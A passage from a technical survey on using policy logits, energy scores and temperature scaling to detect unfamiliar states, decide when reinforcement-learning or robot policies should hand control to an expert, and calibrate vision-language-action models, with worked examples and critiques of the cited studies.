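Suppose a state's four logits all start at 0, which gives an energy of 1.39 at T = 1. Training then raises one action's probability to 0.99, and the other three share the rest equally. The logits still average 0, but they are now 4.27 for the best action and −1.42 for each of the others, and the energy is 4.28. In a state the agent never visits, the logits might all be 5. The policy has no preference among the actions there, but the energy is 6.39. Like a classifier's loss, the policy's objective does not correct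 the overall level of the logits.

The following identity separates the two parts of the energy score for N actions:

E_T(s) = z_mean − (T/N) · Σ log π_T(a | s), with the sum over all actions a.

The second term depends only on the action probabilities, so the average logit, z_mean, is the only part that contains information the softmax discards. Subtracting z_mean from the energy score and repeating the comparison would show whether energy works in Minigrid because of the logits' overall level or only because it summarizes the probabilities better.

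In a real network, states share weights, so an update in one state also changes the logits in others, and average logits do change. This may well lower the energy of unfamiliar states relative to familiar ones, as the Minigrid histograms suggest. But detection requires the energy of visited states to rise more than that of unvisited states, and Proposition 1 covers only visited states.

### A penalty during the teacher's training

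A designer can set the overall level of the logits directly. Deng and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the teacher's training loss, adapted from the image work of Liu and colleagues:

L_energy = average of max(0, m_in − E(s))² over familiar states + average of max(0, E(s) − m_out)² over unfamiliar states

It penalizes familiar states whose energy is below m_in and unfamiliar states whose energy is above m_out. The familiar states come from the teacher's recent experience, and the unfamiliar ones from an agent that acts at random in the student's environment.

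The penalty can work without changing the policy, because it can shift all of a state's logits together. Consistent with this, the teacher's final return in two Minigrid tasks was the same with and without the penalty. With the penalty, training converged sooner, after 60,000 steps instead of 100,000 in the goal-room task and after 220,000 instead of 260,000 in the locked-door task.

The printed margins are odd, however. In Minigrid, m_in is 10 and m_out is 15, so a familiar state with an energy of 11 and an unfamiliar one with an energy of 14 incur no penalty, even though the familiar state should have the higher energy. To force a gap between them, m_in would have to be larger than m_out.

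The first term may create most of the energy gap between familiar and unfamiliar states. An untrained network with seven logits near zero has an energy of about log 7, or 1.95. The penalty pushes the energy of familiar states up to at least 10, but doesn't affect unfamiliar states unless their energy rises above 15. The gap appears as long as the network doesn't raise the energy of unfamiliar states along with that of familiar ones, which the formula doesn't prevent.

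Deng and colleagues tried six pairs of margins and concluded that the choice hardly matters, because they found no significant difference in separation (p-values from 0.11 to 0.25). With only a few training runs per pair, their tests could easily have missed a real difference. They also never tried setting m_in above m_out, the only arrangement that would enforce a gap.

Using states from the student's environment also gives the teacher a preview of its later task. To check whether this mattered, Deng and colleagues instead drew the unfamiliar states uniformly from all possible Minigrid observations, and the student did about as well. This makes the penalty more practical, but it still requires access to the teacher's training, whereas ODIN and plain energy work on an already trained policy.

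### What the advice did for the student

In the goal-room task, the student received advice from a teacher that was 96% optimal on its own task. Advice filtered by the energy score made the student 46.1% better than training from scratch, while unfiltered advice made it only 6.1% better, so most of the benefit came from withholding advice in the right states.

The locked-door task, in which the student first has to fetch a key, was harder. Familiar and unfamiliar states overlapped more in energy than in the goal-room task, but states before the agent had the key still scored lower than states after. This difference is useful because the teacher can help only with the walk to the goal. With q = 0, the loosest threshold, the student did 11–17% better than one trained from scratch, depending on which of the teacher's states set the threshold. A stricter threshold raised the improvement to 35–40%.

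A weaker teacher limits these gains, as Deng and colleagues acknowledge. An energy-based detector can't remove that limit, because energy reflects how strongly the teacher favors an action, not whether that action is right. With two actions and the same average logit, a teacher that puts 90% on the wrong move has the same energy as one that puts 90% on the right move. The main Minigrid teachers had trained well past convergence, for 200,000 steps in the goal-room task and 800,000 in the locked-door task, so their results don't show how the filter works with a half-trained policy.

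The student's gain also depends on how quickly the advice fades, as a comparison with an earlier method by Campbell and colleagues showed. That method uses the teacher's predictions of return instead of its action probabilities. It keeps training a copy of the teacher's value network on the student's experience, and allows advice where the copy's predictions are still close to the original's. Even unfiltered advice beat training from scratch when advice faded exponentially, as in the first version of Campbell's method, but only energy-filtered advice clearly did so when it faded linearly.

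The energy filter did best under both schedules, partly because it works from the first step. The rival method, which uses the gap between the two value networks, didn't begin to separate useful from harmful advice until the student was more than halfway through training. By then, the energy-filtered student had converged. Delaying the advice helped the rival method, but only about half of the delayed versions beat training from scratch.

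JumpStart RL lets the teacher act for the first part of each episode, then hands over to the student. Deng and colleagues tried eight configurations of it and used an average one, rather than the best one, in the main comparison. This probably doesn't change the ranking, since they describe JumpStart RL as performing poorly in all eight.

#### Overcooked

The second test environment was a single-player version of Overcooked, a cooking game. The agent puts three matching ingredients in a pot, waits 20 steps, collects a dish and delivers the soup. Each correct delivery earns a reward of 20, and the active recipe changes at random after every delivery. Even the smaller of the two kitchens has about 2.16 trillion possible states, far too many for a teacher to keep a list of those it has visited. A score computed from the logits is attractive because it needs no such list.

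| Teacher's recipes | Student's recipes | Stations in the kitchen | q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onion, tomato | Onion, tomato, fish | Same | 0.5 |
| Onion | Onion, tomato, fish | Same | 0.5 |
| Onion, tomato | Tomato, fish | Fish replaces onion | 0.2 |

In all three cases and both kitchens, the energy-filtered student learned faster and finished with a higher return than every other student. Unfiltered advice did worst in the larger, ring-shaped kitchen, where the student's return became unstable and declined as training went on.

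When only the recipes changed, the energy scores in the student's task formed two distinct groups, one for recipes the teacher knew and one for those it didn't. The groups were less distinct in the third case. The teacher knew how to make tomato soup, but the kitchen now had a fish station instead of onions, which lowered the energy of the tomato-soup states too. A threshold at q = 0.5 would have blocked much of the teacher's useful advice, so Deng and colleagues lowered q to 0.2.

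The threshold is harder to adjust outside transfer learning. There, a designer can try several thresholds and compare the student's returns. Someone monitoring a deployed policy has to set the threshold before the unfamiliar states arrive, without knowing how much an irrelevant change will lower the scores of states the policy can still handle.

### An energy score for Gaussian policies

A Gaussian policy has no logits, so Deng and colleagues derive an energy score from its standard deviations:

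E(s) = Σ log σ_i(s), with the sum over the d action dimensions.

For continuous actions, the energy method treats the exponent of the Gaussian as an energy for each action and integrates over all actions. This gives the normalizing factor (2π)^(d/2) · σ_1·σ_2·…·σ_d, whose logarithm is the score above plus a constant. As with discrete actions, states with high scores count as familiar.

This reverses the usual reading of a policy's uncertainty. The entropy of the same Gaussian is

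H(s) = E(s) + (d/2)·log(2πe)

so the energy score is the policy entropy minus a constant. PEOC, the entropy detector from the CoinRun experiments, flags states with high entropy, while this score flags states with low entropy. On any given Gaussian policy, the two AUROCs add up to 1: if one detector reaches 0.9, the other gets 0.1.

The tests used Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm in which each action is four numbers. In one test, the teacher had learned to open a window, and the student had to learn both to open and to close it. In the other, the teacher knew one way to press a button, and the student had to learn two. Over three training runs per test, the scores again formed two groups, with higher scores on the teacher's own subtask.

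The unfamiliar group had scores of about −2.8. The network keeps every standard deviation at or above 0.5, so the lowest possible score is 4·log 0.5, or −2.77. The teacher's action distribution in unfamiliar states was therefore as narrow as the network allowed. An entropy detector that treats narrow distributions as safe would have approved these states.

Deng and colleagues explain the high scores in familiar states with a second proposition. It concerns the variance of the sampled actions, weighted by how good each action was. If this weighted variance is at least as large as the policy's current variance in every action dimension, and larger in at least one, the next update raises the energy score.

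That condition fails in many ordinary situations. Suppose a one-dimensional policy has a mean of 0 and σ = 1, and the weights fall off as exp(−a²/2) because the best action is 0. The weighted variance is 0.5, so the update narrows the distribution and lowers the score. Training therefore makes a familiar state look less familiar whenever the task calls for precision. The experiments show a milder form of this effect, since scores in familiar states were lower for pressing the button, which needs exact alignment, than for moving the window.

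The proposition also can't explain the results for unfamiliar states. Every standard deviation starts at 1, which gives every state a score of 0 before training. The scores of unfamiliar states then fell to the minimum although the teacher never visited them, so the fall must come from how the network generalizes. A different network or a different lower limit on σ could change the result, so a designer would need to check which way the standard deviation moves before choosing between this score and ordinary entropy.

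### Other tempered scores on learned policies

In early 2020, Sedlmeier and colleagues wrote in a study of value networks that, to their knowledge, nobody had evaluated ODIN or the maximum-probability baseline in reinforcement learning. Later work on agents mostly used other detectors from image classification. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adapts one based on *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a point is from a group's average relative to the group's spread in each direction. The detector treats each action as a class, fits a Gaussian to each class and flags states that are far from these distributions. It uses the policy's choices without relying on the policy's confidence in them.

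The eight detectors in OOD-RL-Bench (Mittag et al., 2026) also do not use the action probabilities. They use the states, changes in the states over time, or the errors of a model that predicts the next state. The benchmark's policy is a DQN, which outputs action values, so computing an ODIN score would first require converting those values to probabilities with a softmax, whose temperature would be in units of reward.

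Tempered scores do appear in recent systems built on language models. In *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain* (2026), a small guide model steers text generation, and a confidence score measures how far to trust it at each step. The method divides the guide's logits by a temperature λ, applies the softmax and computes

C = log N − H_λ

where N is the number of options and H_λ is the entropy of the tempered distribution. C is 0 when the guide has no preference and log N when it is certain. With N fixed, it ranks situations exactly as entropy does, in reverse. The motivation is the same as for PEOC: the guide's distribution is often nearly uniform in unfamiliar contexts. But this is a related use of tempered entropy and not a direct test of the kind that Deng and colleagues ran, since the guide predicts text and need not be a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

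*Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026) comes closer. It trains a controller with REINFORCE to choose what information a language-model agent receives, and examines whether the probability of the controller's chosen action could be used to decide when to call a human. It could not, because almost every episode had low confidence, whether it succeeded or failed. The paper proposes fitting a temperature to held-out episodes as one possible remedy but leaves this for future work.

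Whether a temperature would help depends on why the confidence was low. Suppose the controller has 50 options and the highest-scoring one is 2 points ahead of each of the others. Its probability is only 0.13, although it is more than seven times as likely as any other option. At T = 0.5, its probability rises to 0.53. If successful episodes had larger leads than failed ones, this rescaling would make it easier to choose a sensible threshold. If the leads were equally large in both, the temperature would raise the confidence of successes and failures alike, and the human would still be called at the wrong times.

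## Handing control to an expert in 19 environments

A detector can also determine when a finished policy should give up control. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for this called YRC-Bench, short for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule chooses whether the policy, called the *novice*, or an *expert* acts. Unlike the student in the teacher experiments, the novice doesn't learn from the expert, so the expert's help can improve only the reward earned in that episode.

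The novice has mastered a set of training tasks, and the expert has mastered the test tasks. The designer has to choose in advance a rule for handing control to the expert, using only the novice and the training tasks.

| Collection | Environments | Training tasks | Test tasks | Novice's return alone, as a share of the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 3 | Simple grids | Larger or more complex grids | 0.23 |
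| Procgen | 11 | Easy video-game levels | Hard levels | 0.32 |
| CLIPort | 5 | Robot-arm tasks with one set of objects | New shapes and colors | 0.45 |

The Minigrid and Procgen novices learned with PPO. The novices in the five CLIPort environments, out of 19 in total, learned from 100 demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning.

### The price of a query

Each step on which the expert acts incurs a penalty of α·R̄, where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks and α is a coefficient between 0 and 1. At α = 1, an expert that acts at every step nets about zero, because the penalty cancels the reward.

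Suppose the expert earns a return of 10 in 50 steps, so R̄ is 0.2, while the novice alone earns 3. A detector that hands control to the expert for 10 of the 50 steps raises the return to 7. Its net return is 7 − 2α, compared with 10 − 10α for the expert alone.

| Price α | Novice alone | Detector | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3 | 6.67 | 8.33 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 2.50 | 4.86 | 3.47 |

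The benchmark evaluates each rule at six values of the query penalty α, from 1/6 to 1, and scores it by the area under the curve of net return against α. A rule keeps the same threshold at every penalty, so its expected net return is a straight line in α, and the area under that line is its width times its height at the midpoint, α = 7/12. The benchmark therefore ranks rules as if the query penalty were always 7/12 of R̄, and the ranking may not suit someone whose penalty is much lower or higher. In the example, using the expert alone is best at the lowest penalty, even though the detector has the larger area.

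At the middle penalty for asking, an expert that always acts keeps 5/12 of its return, or about 42%. Always asking therefore beats never asking whenever the novice alone gets less than 42% of the expert's return. Going by the averages above, this is typical in Minigrid and Procgen but not in CLIPort.

A detector should also beat a rule that asks the expert for help at random. In the example, asking with probability 0.2 at every step would also use about 10 queries. If that also raised the return to 7, the detector's choice of when to ask would add nothing to the return. Unlike computing an AUROC, this comparison doesn't require labeling states as familiar or unfamiliar.

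### Five scores and their thresholds

Five of the rules compute a score from the novice's logits and call the expert when the score is low. The last column gives the values for the four-move example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0.

| Score | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Largest logit | max z(a) | 4 |
| Maximum probability | max π(a \| s) | 0.83 |
| Margin | Highest probability minus second-highest | 0.72 |
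| Negative entropy | −H(s) | −0.60 |
| Energy | log Σ exp(z(a)) | 4.19 |

None of these rules has a tuned temperature. Danesh and colleagues include a temperature in their energy formula but fix it at 1. The paper's appendix is the version to implement, because the formula in the main text has the inequality reversed and would call the expert when the novice is most confident.

A sixth rule uses Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to map familiar inputs close to a single point, so an input's distance from that point indicates how unfamiliar it is. Its input can be the raw observation, the novice's hidden features, the novice's action probabilities or any combination of these.

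The scores have very different ranges, so the benchmark uses percentiles as candidate thresholds. A weakened novice, with half the PPO training (or 10 demonstrations instead of 100), attempts 64 training tasks. Every tenth percentile of its scores, from the 0th to the 100th, is a candidate. The eleven candidates range from almost never calling the expert to nearly always calling it.

To choose among the thresholds, the designer first runs the test on the training tasks, with the weakened novice standing in for the novice and the full novice for the expert. The designer then runs the real test with the threshold that gave the largest area.

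If the weakened novice does much better on the training tasks than the real novice will do on the test tasks, it needs less help, and the rehearsal may favor a threshold at which the real novice asks for help too rarely. Danesh and colleagues report good results as long as the weakened novice's return is no more than five times the real novice's. Checking this ratio requires the real novice's return on the test tasks, which a designer may not know before deployment.

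The weakened novice makes mistakes because its training stopped early, when its action probabilities may still be fairly even, whereas the full novice makes mistakes because the tasks are new, and it may give its wrong actions high probability. A threshold that catches the weakened novice's mistakes could easily miss the full novice's.

These differences had little effect in most environments. When Danesh and colleagues chose the settings using the real expert and the real test tasks, performance clearly improved only in two Procgen games, CoinRun and Bossfight.

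### No rule was reliably best

The most successful rules each came first in only three of the 19 environments. As a group, the rules tuned in the rehearsal did better than the fixed rules in 14 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did at least as well, either always asking, never asking or asking with a 50% chance at each step. Coming first means having the highest average, however small the lead, so some of the wins may be luck.

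These figures come from the revised paper, which compares ten methods: the six scored rules, the three fixed ones, and asking at random with a tuned probability. An earlier version reported 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies. The 23 probably include each choice of input for Deep SVDD and for the oracle described below as a separate method.

Asking the expert at random did surprisingly well, beating Deep SVDD in several environments. The probability of asking can be tuned to 0 or 1, which means never or always asking, and one of those is often a decent choice at the benchmark's middle penalty for asking.

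The logit scores beat Deep SVDD in one environment, lost to it in two and tied in the other 16. The comparison averages over the variants of each method and uses the spread between variants as its error bar, so one variant can do very well even where the methods tie. Still, Danesh and colleagues reasonably conclude that the logit scores, which need less computation, are often good enough.

Simple scores matched or came close to the best known performance in three environments. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and unlock a door, the largest logit matched it. In LavaGap, where stepping into lava is fatal, the margin and one version of Deep SVDD came closest. In Climber, a Procgen game, the logit scores' performance was statistically indistinguishable from the best known.

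### Is a single threshold too simple?

The best known performance comes from an *oracle*, a neural network trained with PPO on the test tasks, with the real expert, to decide when to hand over control. No designer would have this access before deployment, so the oracle is only used to estimate how much better a rule could be. When Danesh and colleagues replaced the threshold rules with the oracle's candidates, performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19 environments.

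The gap was widest in CLIPort, where even the weakest version of the oracle beat every other rule on all five tasks. On a box-packing task it scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the best logit scores, a relative gap of 13.7%. On a task of stacking blocks into a pyramid, the gap was at least 40.3%.

Danesh and colleagues conclude that the threshold rules are too simple, since each can only compare one number with one cutoff. But the oracle also had the advantage of training on the test tasks, and some versions of it used the raw observation, which the logit scores don't use.

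Two results help distinguish between these explanations. Choosing a threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions barely helped in most environments, so this knowledge is of little use to a rule that can only move its threshold. The version of the oracle that scored 0.83 on packing boxes used only the novice's action probabilities as input. Maximum probability, margin and entropy use the same input, so extra information can't explain the oracle's lead over them.

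None of the five scores depends on which action has the highest probability. The maximum probability, for example, is 0.95 whether the novice gives that probability to "jump" or to "walk". If the novice's jumps usually fail in the test tasks but its walking is fine, a good rule would ask for help whenever it is about to jump. No confidence threshold can express that rule, but a network that receives all the action probabilities can learn it.

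However, the network would have to learn it from jumps that failed in the test tasks. The benchmark therefore shows that single thresholds miss a lot of reward, but not that a more flexible rule trained only on familiar tasks would earn it. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that more flexible rules overfit more easily and that their rehearsal may not detect this.

In 15 of the 19 environments, the oracle did best when its inputs included the raw observation. The advantage was small in Minigrid, where observations are simple, and larger in the more visually complex collections. This suggests that the novice's hidden features and action probabilities often lack information that would show when it needs help.

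### Asking a mentor after the coin has moved

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studied goal misgeneralization, in which an agent learns a goal that coincides with the intended one during training but not afterwards. In CoinRun, for example, the coin is normally at the far right of every level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that when the coin was moved to random places, trained agents could run past it to the end of the level, as if they had learned "move right" instead of "move to the coin". Such an agent plays competently throughout, so it may never look uncertain when it goes wrong.

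Trinh and colleagues trained one agent on levels with the coin at the far right and an expert on levels with the coin in random places. They tested the first agent on 1,000 levels with the coin moved, where reaching the coin earned 10 and anything else earned 0. Whenever the agent's detection score crossed a threshold, the expert chose its action for one step.

The agent used one of five scores to decide when to ask the expert for help: the maximum probability, the largest logit, the entropy, the probability of the sampled action, or the logit of the sampled action. With each score, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, and the five scores did not differ significantly. But asking at random, equally often, did significantly better than using any of them.

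The thresholds, which came from percentiles of the agent's scores on its training levels, help to explain this. A threshold that would have flagged 20% of training steps also flagged about 20% of test steps, and the same held for the other percentiles. If every step of a test level counts as unfamiliar, the true and false positive rates are about equal at every threshold, which gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Some of this is expected because most of a test level looks like a training level, but a useful score would still have to pick out the few steps that matter.

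The agent mostly handed control to the expert at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely did so when it reached the coin in the middle of a level.

Asking for help at random can work better than asking only in one place. Suppose help is useful only during the 10 steps around the coin. An agent that asks with a 20% chance at each step has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of getting help at least once during those steps. An agent that asks only at the wall has no chance, even if it asks equally often overall.

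One step of help may be especially ineffective at the wall. If the expert moves the agent one step back toward the coin, the agent may regain its confidence and run to the right again. Trinh and colleagues suggest longer periods of help as future work.

Longer periods would also avoid frequent handovers, which neither study penalizes. *Problem setting*, part of the documentation for duo-ai, a software package for the same problem, adds a second penalty that applies to every switch of control. In a 50-step episode, random asking at 20% changes control about 16 times on average, while a single block of ten expert steps changes it at most twice. Random asking might look much less attractive if a person had to take over each time.

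Because the action scores missed the coin, Trinh and colleagues tried Deep SVDD, which can look for anomalies in the observation itself. It did only slightly better than the action scores when its input was the raw image. It did clearly better with the agent's hidden features, but only about as well as asking for help at random, and its requests showed no connection with the coin's appearance.

They also trained two rules directly on the test levels, much like the oracle in YRC-Bench. Both did far better than every other method and beat the expert playing alone, so the original agent must have played better than the expert in some states.

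| Input to the trained rule | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's hidden features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The rule based on the image consistently triggered a request for help when a coin appeared in the middle of the level. The rule based on the hidden features tended to trigger one near ledges, whether or not a coin was there. This worked well because many coins were on ledges, where the expert's advice on how to jump would often lead the agent to the coin.

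Trinh and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. That is plausible, because an agent that always finds the coin at the end of the level can earn full reward without looking for it. But the evidence is indirect, since a rule trained for reward might ignore information about the coin if ledges were an easier cue. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to predict from the hidden features whether a coin is in view.

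The ledge rule also shows that a rule can improve an agent's decisions without recognizing what is unfamiliar. The hidden features held useful information about where the agent needed help, but finding it required training on the test levels. Training may also help language-model agents decide when to ask for help. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report that leading coding agents score 75–89% with full information but only 4–24% when they must notice for themselves that a task is ambiguous. They also report that reinforcement learning can close this gap.

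### What a temperature could have changed

Temperature scaling would probably have helped very little in the mentor study, because the agent computes its logits from the same hidden features that seem to leave out the coin. The five scores also performed alike even though they order states differently, so another ordering is unlikely to have helped much.

In YRC-Bench, the answer depends on the score:

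- **Largest logit.** Temperature has no effect, because dividing every logit by T keeps the states in the same order.
- **Margin.** Temperature can reorder some states, but two tied top actions give a margin of 0 at any temperature. At high temperatures the margin is approximately (z₁ − z₂)/(N·T), where z₁ and z₂ are the two largest logits, so states are ranked by the gap between them.
- **Energy.** As T falls toward 0, the energy score approaches the largest logit. The benchmark has therefore already tested the low end of the temperature range as well as T = 1.
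- **Maximum probability and entropy.** With three or more actions, temperature can change which states look most suspicious, as the earlier derivations show.

CLIPort offers the most room for such a change, because its policies choose from a map with one logit per pixel. For example, a map might have 10,000 pixels. In a familiar state, 100 pixels on an object are good places to grip it, and each has a logit of 10. In an unfamiliar state, one pixel has a logit of 8. All other logits in both states are 0.

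| Temperature | Maximum probability, familiar | Maximum probability, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.230 |
| 2 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 |

At T = 1, the familiar state looks far more suspicious because its object is large and the probability is spread over many pixels. At T = 2, the order is already correct. Real maps are less tidy, but variation in object size could well make the score at T = 1 unreliable.

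A temperature could also correct a mismatch in scale between the two novices. The candidate thresholds come from the weakened novice's scores, but at test time they apply to the full novice, whose logits may be larger after more training. With two actions, a threshold of 0.731 corresponds to a gap of 1 between the logits. If the full novice's gaps are twice as large, a state where the weakened novice had a gap of 0.8 now has a gap of 1.6 and a maximum probability of 0.83, so the novice keeps control instead of handing it to the expert. Dividing only the full novice's logits by 2 would return control to the expert in that state. Using the same temperature for both networks would not change any decisions, because with two actions it moves the threshold and the scores together. A designer could get a similar effect without a separate temperature by lowering the share of familiar states that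 count as safe.

A confidence score does not depend on which action the novice prefers, whatever the temperature, so it could not reproduce a rule such as asking for help before every jump. Such rules may explain part of the packing-boxes oracle's lead.

Testing a tempered score on YRC-Bench would not require retraining any novice or expert. Researchers could choose the temperature and threshold together during the rehearsal, where five temperatures with eleven thresholds each would give 55 candidates. The tempered score would then have to beat both its T = 1 version and asking the expert at random on the test tasks.

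## Robot policies with a temperature fitted to demonstrations

The CLIPort policies in YRC-Bench were trained on demonstrations, which record what an expert did in each state. The expert's actions serve as the labels that reinforcement learning lacks, so a designer can fit a temperature to these policies much as they would to an image classifier. Most work on fitted temperatures in robotics uses policies trained by imitation, so its results are only indirect evidence about policies trained by reinforcement learning.

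An imitation policy is in effect a classifier whose classes are the expert's possible actions. Its training loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often the expert takes each action. If the expert uses two grips equally often, the policy should give each a probability of 0.5, whereas a policy trained only for reward may learn to use just one. An imitation policy can choose the action the expert would choose and still fail to complete the task.

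### Fitting T to an expert's actions

*Uncertainty-Aware Deployment of Pre-trained Language-Conditioned Imitation Learning Policies* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) fitted temperatures to three policies that follow written instructions. PerAct and RVT choose a position and rotation for a gripper in three dimensions, while CLIPort chooses points on an overhead image. For each task, the researchers collected new demonstrations, 25 for PerAct and RVT and 100 for CLIPort, and chose the T that made the expert's actions most likely. The policies had already trained on all these tasks, so each fit adjusted a policy's confidence on a single familiar task.

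Because the fit leaves the most probable action unchanged, Wu and colleagues also changed how the robot chooses. It takes the action whose neighborhood has the highest total probability:

a* = the action a that maximizes Σ π_T(b | s), with the sum over all actions b within a set distance of a.

A drawer opens whether the gripper pulls the handle slightly to the left or slightly to the right, so it makes sense to add the probabilities of neighboring grips together. With this rule, the temperature can change the robot's choice. Suppose one isolated pixel has a logit of 5, five adjacent pixels on an object have logits of 3, and the rest are negligible. At T = 1, the isolated pixel has 60% of the probability and the group has 40%, so the robot reaches for the isolated pixel. At T = 2, the group has 65%, so the robot reaches for the object. The choice changes at T = 2/ln 5, or about 1.24.

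| Policy | Most probable action | Best neighborhood, T = 1 | Best neighborhood, fitted T |
|---|---|---|---|
| PerAct | 0.382 | 0.385 | 0.414 |
| RVT | 0.602 | 0.607 | 0.623 |
| CLIPort | 0.803 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The figures are success rates for PerAct and RVT, and average rewards out of 1 for CLIPort. Fitting T raised the success rate by 0.029 for PerAct and 0.016 for RVT. Each success rate has a standard error of about 0.012, so if the runs were independent, these gains are 1.7 and 1.0 standard errors of the difference. For CLIPort, the fit barely changed the loss, which suggests that its probabilities already matched the expert's choices on each task.

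The only test in unfamiliar scenes used CLIPort. Adding small distractor objects to a block-stacking task cut the average reward from 0.948 to 0.796 when the robot took the most probable action, but only from 0.982 to 0.971 when it summed probabilities over neighborhoods. Since temperature made no difference for CLIPort, the improvement came from the summing. In one case, the robot picked up a distractor under the ordinary rule because a single pixel on it had high confidence. Such a pixel also raises the maximum probability, so a detector based on that score could miss the distractor.

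### Success needs its own labels

*Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) shows by counterexample that expert actions are not enough to calibrate a policy's confidence in success. A task has two steps with two actions each. The right first action earns the whole reward, and the second action has no effect. The expert always takes the right first action and then picks the second at random. A policy that copies the expert perfectly always succeeds, but it gives its second action a probability of 0.5 at any temperature.

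On a real robot, opening or closing the gripper can be irrelevant to success while the arm moves without grasping anything. Estimating the probability of success therefore requires running the policy and recording which episodes succeed.

### Confidence in vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot commands. Many of these models are built on language models and output their commands as tokens. OpenVLA, for example, outputs one token for each of seven action dimensions, six for the arm's motion and one for the gripper.

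Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the highest token probability in each dimension and average them:

c = (1/7) Σ max over k of p_d(k), with the sum over the seven dimensions d.

They compared this confidence, computed before the robot's first move, with whether the robot succeeded. They ran 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task collection in LIBERO, a simulator for tabletop tasks. The table shows some of the results. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The last column gives the success rate times the failure rate, which is the Brier score of a forecast that always equals the success rate.

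| Model and tasks | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 0.936 | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Object | 0.880 | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 0.758 | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.532 | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA, Object | 0.960 | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |

Zollo and Zemel conclude that these models already provide informative confidence signals, but always forecasting the robot's average success rate gives a better Brier score than the token probabilities in all 22 combinations. The comparison slightly favors the constant forecast, which is calculated from the test trials themselves, and the confidences may still rank trials usefully. Even so, calibration errors as low as 0.046 are little help in predicting which trials will fail.

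The direction of the calibration error also varies. NORA succeeded in 96% of its Object trials, so overconfidence can account for at most 0.04 of its 0.210 calibration error. The rest is underconfidence, which a temperature above 1 would make worse.

Confidence becomes more useful once the robot has started moving. In six combinations involving OpenVLA, calibration error fell sharply until about halfway through the task, then leveled off or rose. The gap in confidence between successful and failed trials was also widest around the middle of the task. Late in a failed trial, the robot may have knocked the object out of reach while the policy still assigns high confidence to its next movement. However, the halfway point depends on the episode's final length, which is unknown while the robot is acting.

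Averaging the confidence over all steps so far lowered the Brier score but usually raised the calibration error. It separated failed trials from successful ones better, but left confidence far too high in the failed trials. This may be a good trade-off for detecting failures, because the threshold can be chosen to compensate if every score is too high.

### One scaling for each action dimension

A single temperature flattens or sharpens every dimension together, so it can't lower confidence in the gripper while raising it in the wrist. Zollo and Zemel found that the calibration error differed by up to a factor of two between dimensions. They therefore fitted a separate curve to each one, using a method called Platt scaling:

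c̃ = (1/7) Σ σ(α_d·p_d + β_d), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

Here p_d is the highest token probability in dimension d. The slope α_d determines how strongly that probability affects the result, and β_d shifts the result up or down. The labels are the successes and failures in a random fifth of the trials. Using a separate curve for each dimension works better than a single temperature or a single Platt curve, in some cases reducing the calibration error by almost 20%.

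Separate curves can also change which states look most suspicious. For example, with only two action dimensions, state A might have a gripper probability of 0.95 and a wrist probability of 0.60, while state B has 0.70 and 0.83. Their averages are 0.775 and 0.765, so B looks slightly more suspicious. If the gripper's probability is unrelated to success, the fit might replace it with a constant 0.8 and give the wrist a steep curve with α = 10 and β = −7. The averages then become 0.53 for A and 0.79 for B, so A looks more suspicious. A single rising curve applied to the original average cannot reverse the order. Zollo and Zemel compared the methods by calibration error, which doesn't show whether the new order is better at finding failures.

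Francis-Meretzki and colleagues measured how well scores detect failures. On LIBERO tasks that their predictors had not been trained on, simple scores from OpenVLA's action probabilities, such as maximum probability and average entropy, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56. A small network trained on success labels, which took the same probabilities step by step as input, reached 0.73. The action probabilities therefore contained information about failure that the simple scores did not capture.

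The network learns by a method from reinforcement learning. At each step it predicts the chance of success, and the loss penalizes the difference between that prediction and the next one. Only the last prediction is compared with the actual outcome. If success is the only reward and the discount factor γ is 1, the policy's expected return equals its chance of success, so the network estimates both. Designers could train the same kind of predictor for a policy that learned by reinforcement learning, since the training uses outcomes and doesn't require expert actions.

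### When the robot hands over control

*Uncertainty-Calibrated Safety Gating for Vision–Language–Action Manipulation Under Domain Shift* (Ghaleb, Allahloh and colleagues, 2026) used a fitted temperature to decide when a robot should stop relying on its policy. A simulated arm had to fetch an object from a drawer or sort objects on a cluttered table. Its policy was OpenVLA, adapted to each task with 50 or 70 scripted demonstrations. The researchers then changed the lighting, textures, clutter or camera quality, or all of these together, at three levels of severity. On its own, the policy succeeded every time under normal conditions and 57.5% of the time under the changed ones.

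The temperature here scales a single probability of success instead of a whole action distribution. If q is the uncalibrated probability, then

p = σ(z/T), with z = log(q/(1 − q))

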